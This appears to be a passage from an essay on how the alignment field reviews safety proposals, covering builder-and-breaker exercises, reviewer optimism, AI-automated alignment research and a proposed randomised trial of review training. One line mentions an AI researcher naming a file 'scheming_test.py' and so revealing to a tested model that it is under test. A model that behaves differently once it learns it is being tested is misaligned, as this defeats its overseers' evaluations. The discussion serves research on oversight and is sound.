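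Exercises based only on argument may also teach people to reject too much. In a builder and breaker exercise, people usually drop a proposal once the breaker describes a convincing failure. If the breaker is wrong, nobody finds out, because the scheme is never built. If most proposals are bad, someone who rejects everything will be right most of the time and will rarely hear about the exceptions.

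A commenter on Wentworth's post worried that people reject ideas merely because they might fail. If no idea is certain to work, the commenter argued, researchers could abandon many ideas too early. Wentworth answered that a new field always brings surprises, so a scheme that breaks at the first surprise is sure to fail in practice. He said that critics should consider how broadly a counterexample generalises, and that newcomers often overlook this when they defend a scheme by calling one particular failure unlikely.

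Quintin Pope replied that it is very hard to reason correctly about such things without experiments, and that the field often dismisses ideas for the wrong reasons. Pope's example was rewarding an AI for making people smile, which Pope thought was probably a terrible idea but hadn't seen anyone clearly explain why it was bound to fail. Wentworth thought this didn't matter much for deciding what to work on, and that one or two people could pursue an unlikely idea while everyone else moved on.

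People who try to break a proposal sometimes learn that a counterexample is invalid, as Armstrong's critic did with the lottery counterexample and a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's proposal did later. This happens mainly when the proposal is precise and its defenders reply to the objection.

Reviewers learn much less about whether it was right to abandon an approach than about whether the counterexample to it was valid. The 2015 indifference formula failed, but the idea of evaluating normal operation and shutdown separately returned in 2016 and 2024 with causal interventions. Someone who concluded in 2015 that indifference was a dead end would have had a valid counterexample but might still have predicted poorly.

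The quality of the opposition matters too. Geoffrey Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his own Go gets worse when he plays too many weak opponents, because he picks up moves that work only against them. Builders who practise against weak breakers could develop similar habits, and breakers who see only weak proposals may come to expect every idea to fail quickly.

Organisers could learn whether they had rejected good proposals by following up on some of them, as Cortes and Lawrence did with papers. For example, a contest might choose 10 of 100 rejected entries at random and pay a second team to develop them. If two led to something useful, the best estimate would be that 20 of the 100 were missed opportunities. With such a small sample, the true number could be from about 3 to 56, so several contests would need to combine their results.

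### Automated research as a test of review

Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others announced in 2026, is trying one of the ideas on Wentworth's 2022 list. It plans to use AI to do much of its alignment research, and hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders believe that people now acquire research taste through long experience and intensive mentoring, and that AI models don't yet have as much of it as the best researchers. They want experts to choose the research directions while models do mathematics and run experiments. They also plan to record the experts' choices so that models can learn from them.

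Resolution's founders expect theory and experiments to act as two different filters against false progress. Suppose each filter lets through 20% of bad ideas. If their errors are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad ideas pass both. But if the proof and the experiment use the same mistaken definition of honesty, as many as 20% could pass both.

Automation has had some success where results are easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known faults that public benchmarks or automated audits can detect. The human baseline came from 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant fault. The paper warns that they may not represent the strongest researchers and that the results may not extend to open-ended work. The trial supports part of the idea that Wentworth dismissed, but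 it doesn't settle whether AI can help with the problems he considered hardest.

Those problems are harder to review. Bowkis and colleagues say choosing research directions is a task on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They also expect AIs doing research to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that this is a test.

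Science has often recovered from bad taste. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether until experiments and a new theory forced them to abandon the idea. Safety researchers may not have time to recover this way, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. Irving made the same comparison with capabilities work, where developers who make a mistake get a weak model, notice and try again. They might not get a second attempt after a similar mistake about alignment.

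Irving warns that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and that optimism makes this worse. Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 schemes, of which 100 are sound. Reviewers who approve 90% of the sound schemes and 10% of the unsound ones will approve 90 of each, so half of the approved schemes will work. If optimism leads them to approve 30% of the unsound schemes, or 270, only a quarter of the approved schemes will work.

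Hiring more reviewers wouldn't correct a bias they all share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random noise in human answers, which enough samples can average out, from systematic error. Ten reviewers who all hope that a scheme will work may approve it with more confidence than one would.

Irving wants Resolution to celebrate negative results as much as positive ones. Complexity theorists already do this. Three of their best-known results are barriers, which show that whole families of methods can't settle whether P equals NP. Researchers who can build a reputation by finding an obstacle have a reason to look for one. This fits Bloor's suggestion that the rewards in a field affect how its members treat counterexamples.

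Automation could also reduce the supply of people with taste. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that their recruitment may leave fewer opportunities for such researchers. If they are right that people acquire taste through intensive mentoring, the field will need other organisations to provide it.

### A study that could compare the practices

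A randomised trial could separate the effect of arguing about proposals from the effect of learning what happened to them. Newcomers would spend eight weeks on the same past proposals, in four groups:

| | Learn each proposal's later history | Don't learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Build and break proposals | Group A | Group B |
| Read and discuss proposals | Group C | Group D |

The histories would cover proposals that participants had rejected as well as those they had liked. Everyone would take tests of the three skills before and after the eight weeks, using unfamiliar material. They would predict the better idea in each of 40 pairs, look for flaws in a mixture of sound and unsound proposals, and choose among repairs. Examiners who didn't know which group a participant was in would mark the answers.

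If the worry about unchecked rejections is correct, group B will reject more unsound proposals than group D but also more sound ones. Group A should reject more unsound proposals without rejecting more sound ones. Group C would show whether people can get most of the benefit by studying outcomes without playing the game.

The number of participants needed depends on how noisy the scores are. Chance adds an error of about 8 percentage points to one person's score on 40 pairs. If people's underlying accuracy also varies by about 5 points, the trial would need about 110 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit from either kind of training. Detecting whether outcomes increase the game's benefit by 5 points would take about 440. That is many more than the dozen people Wentworth trained, but the contest entrant guessed that 100 to 500 people or more engaged with the latent-knowledge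 report.

Organisers could add one group with mentors and another with a proof checker. Conference and retrospective reviews are too slow for an eight-week trial, so studying them would require following people for several years. Meanwhile, participants could record predictions about current proposals, which would later provide evidence from cases whose outcomes nobody could have looked up.

The test material would need known answers. Formal proposals are suitable because reviewers can use arithmetic to check whether a counterexample works. For less formal judgments, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using the notes, code and documents from completed research projects. The trial couldn't establish whether skill on these cases carries over to AI systems that exceed human abilities, because nobody has known answers for those systems.

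Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them with AI assistance. A small change to this exercise would test Irving's warning. Half the reviewers would receive a report concluding that a safety scheme works, and half would receive a version with the same planted error but the opposite conclusion. If reviewers found the error less often in the favourable version, the difference would measure their optimism, and organisers could then see which review practices reduced it.
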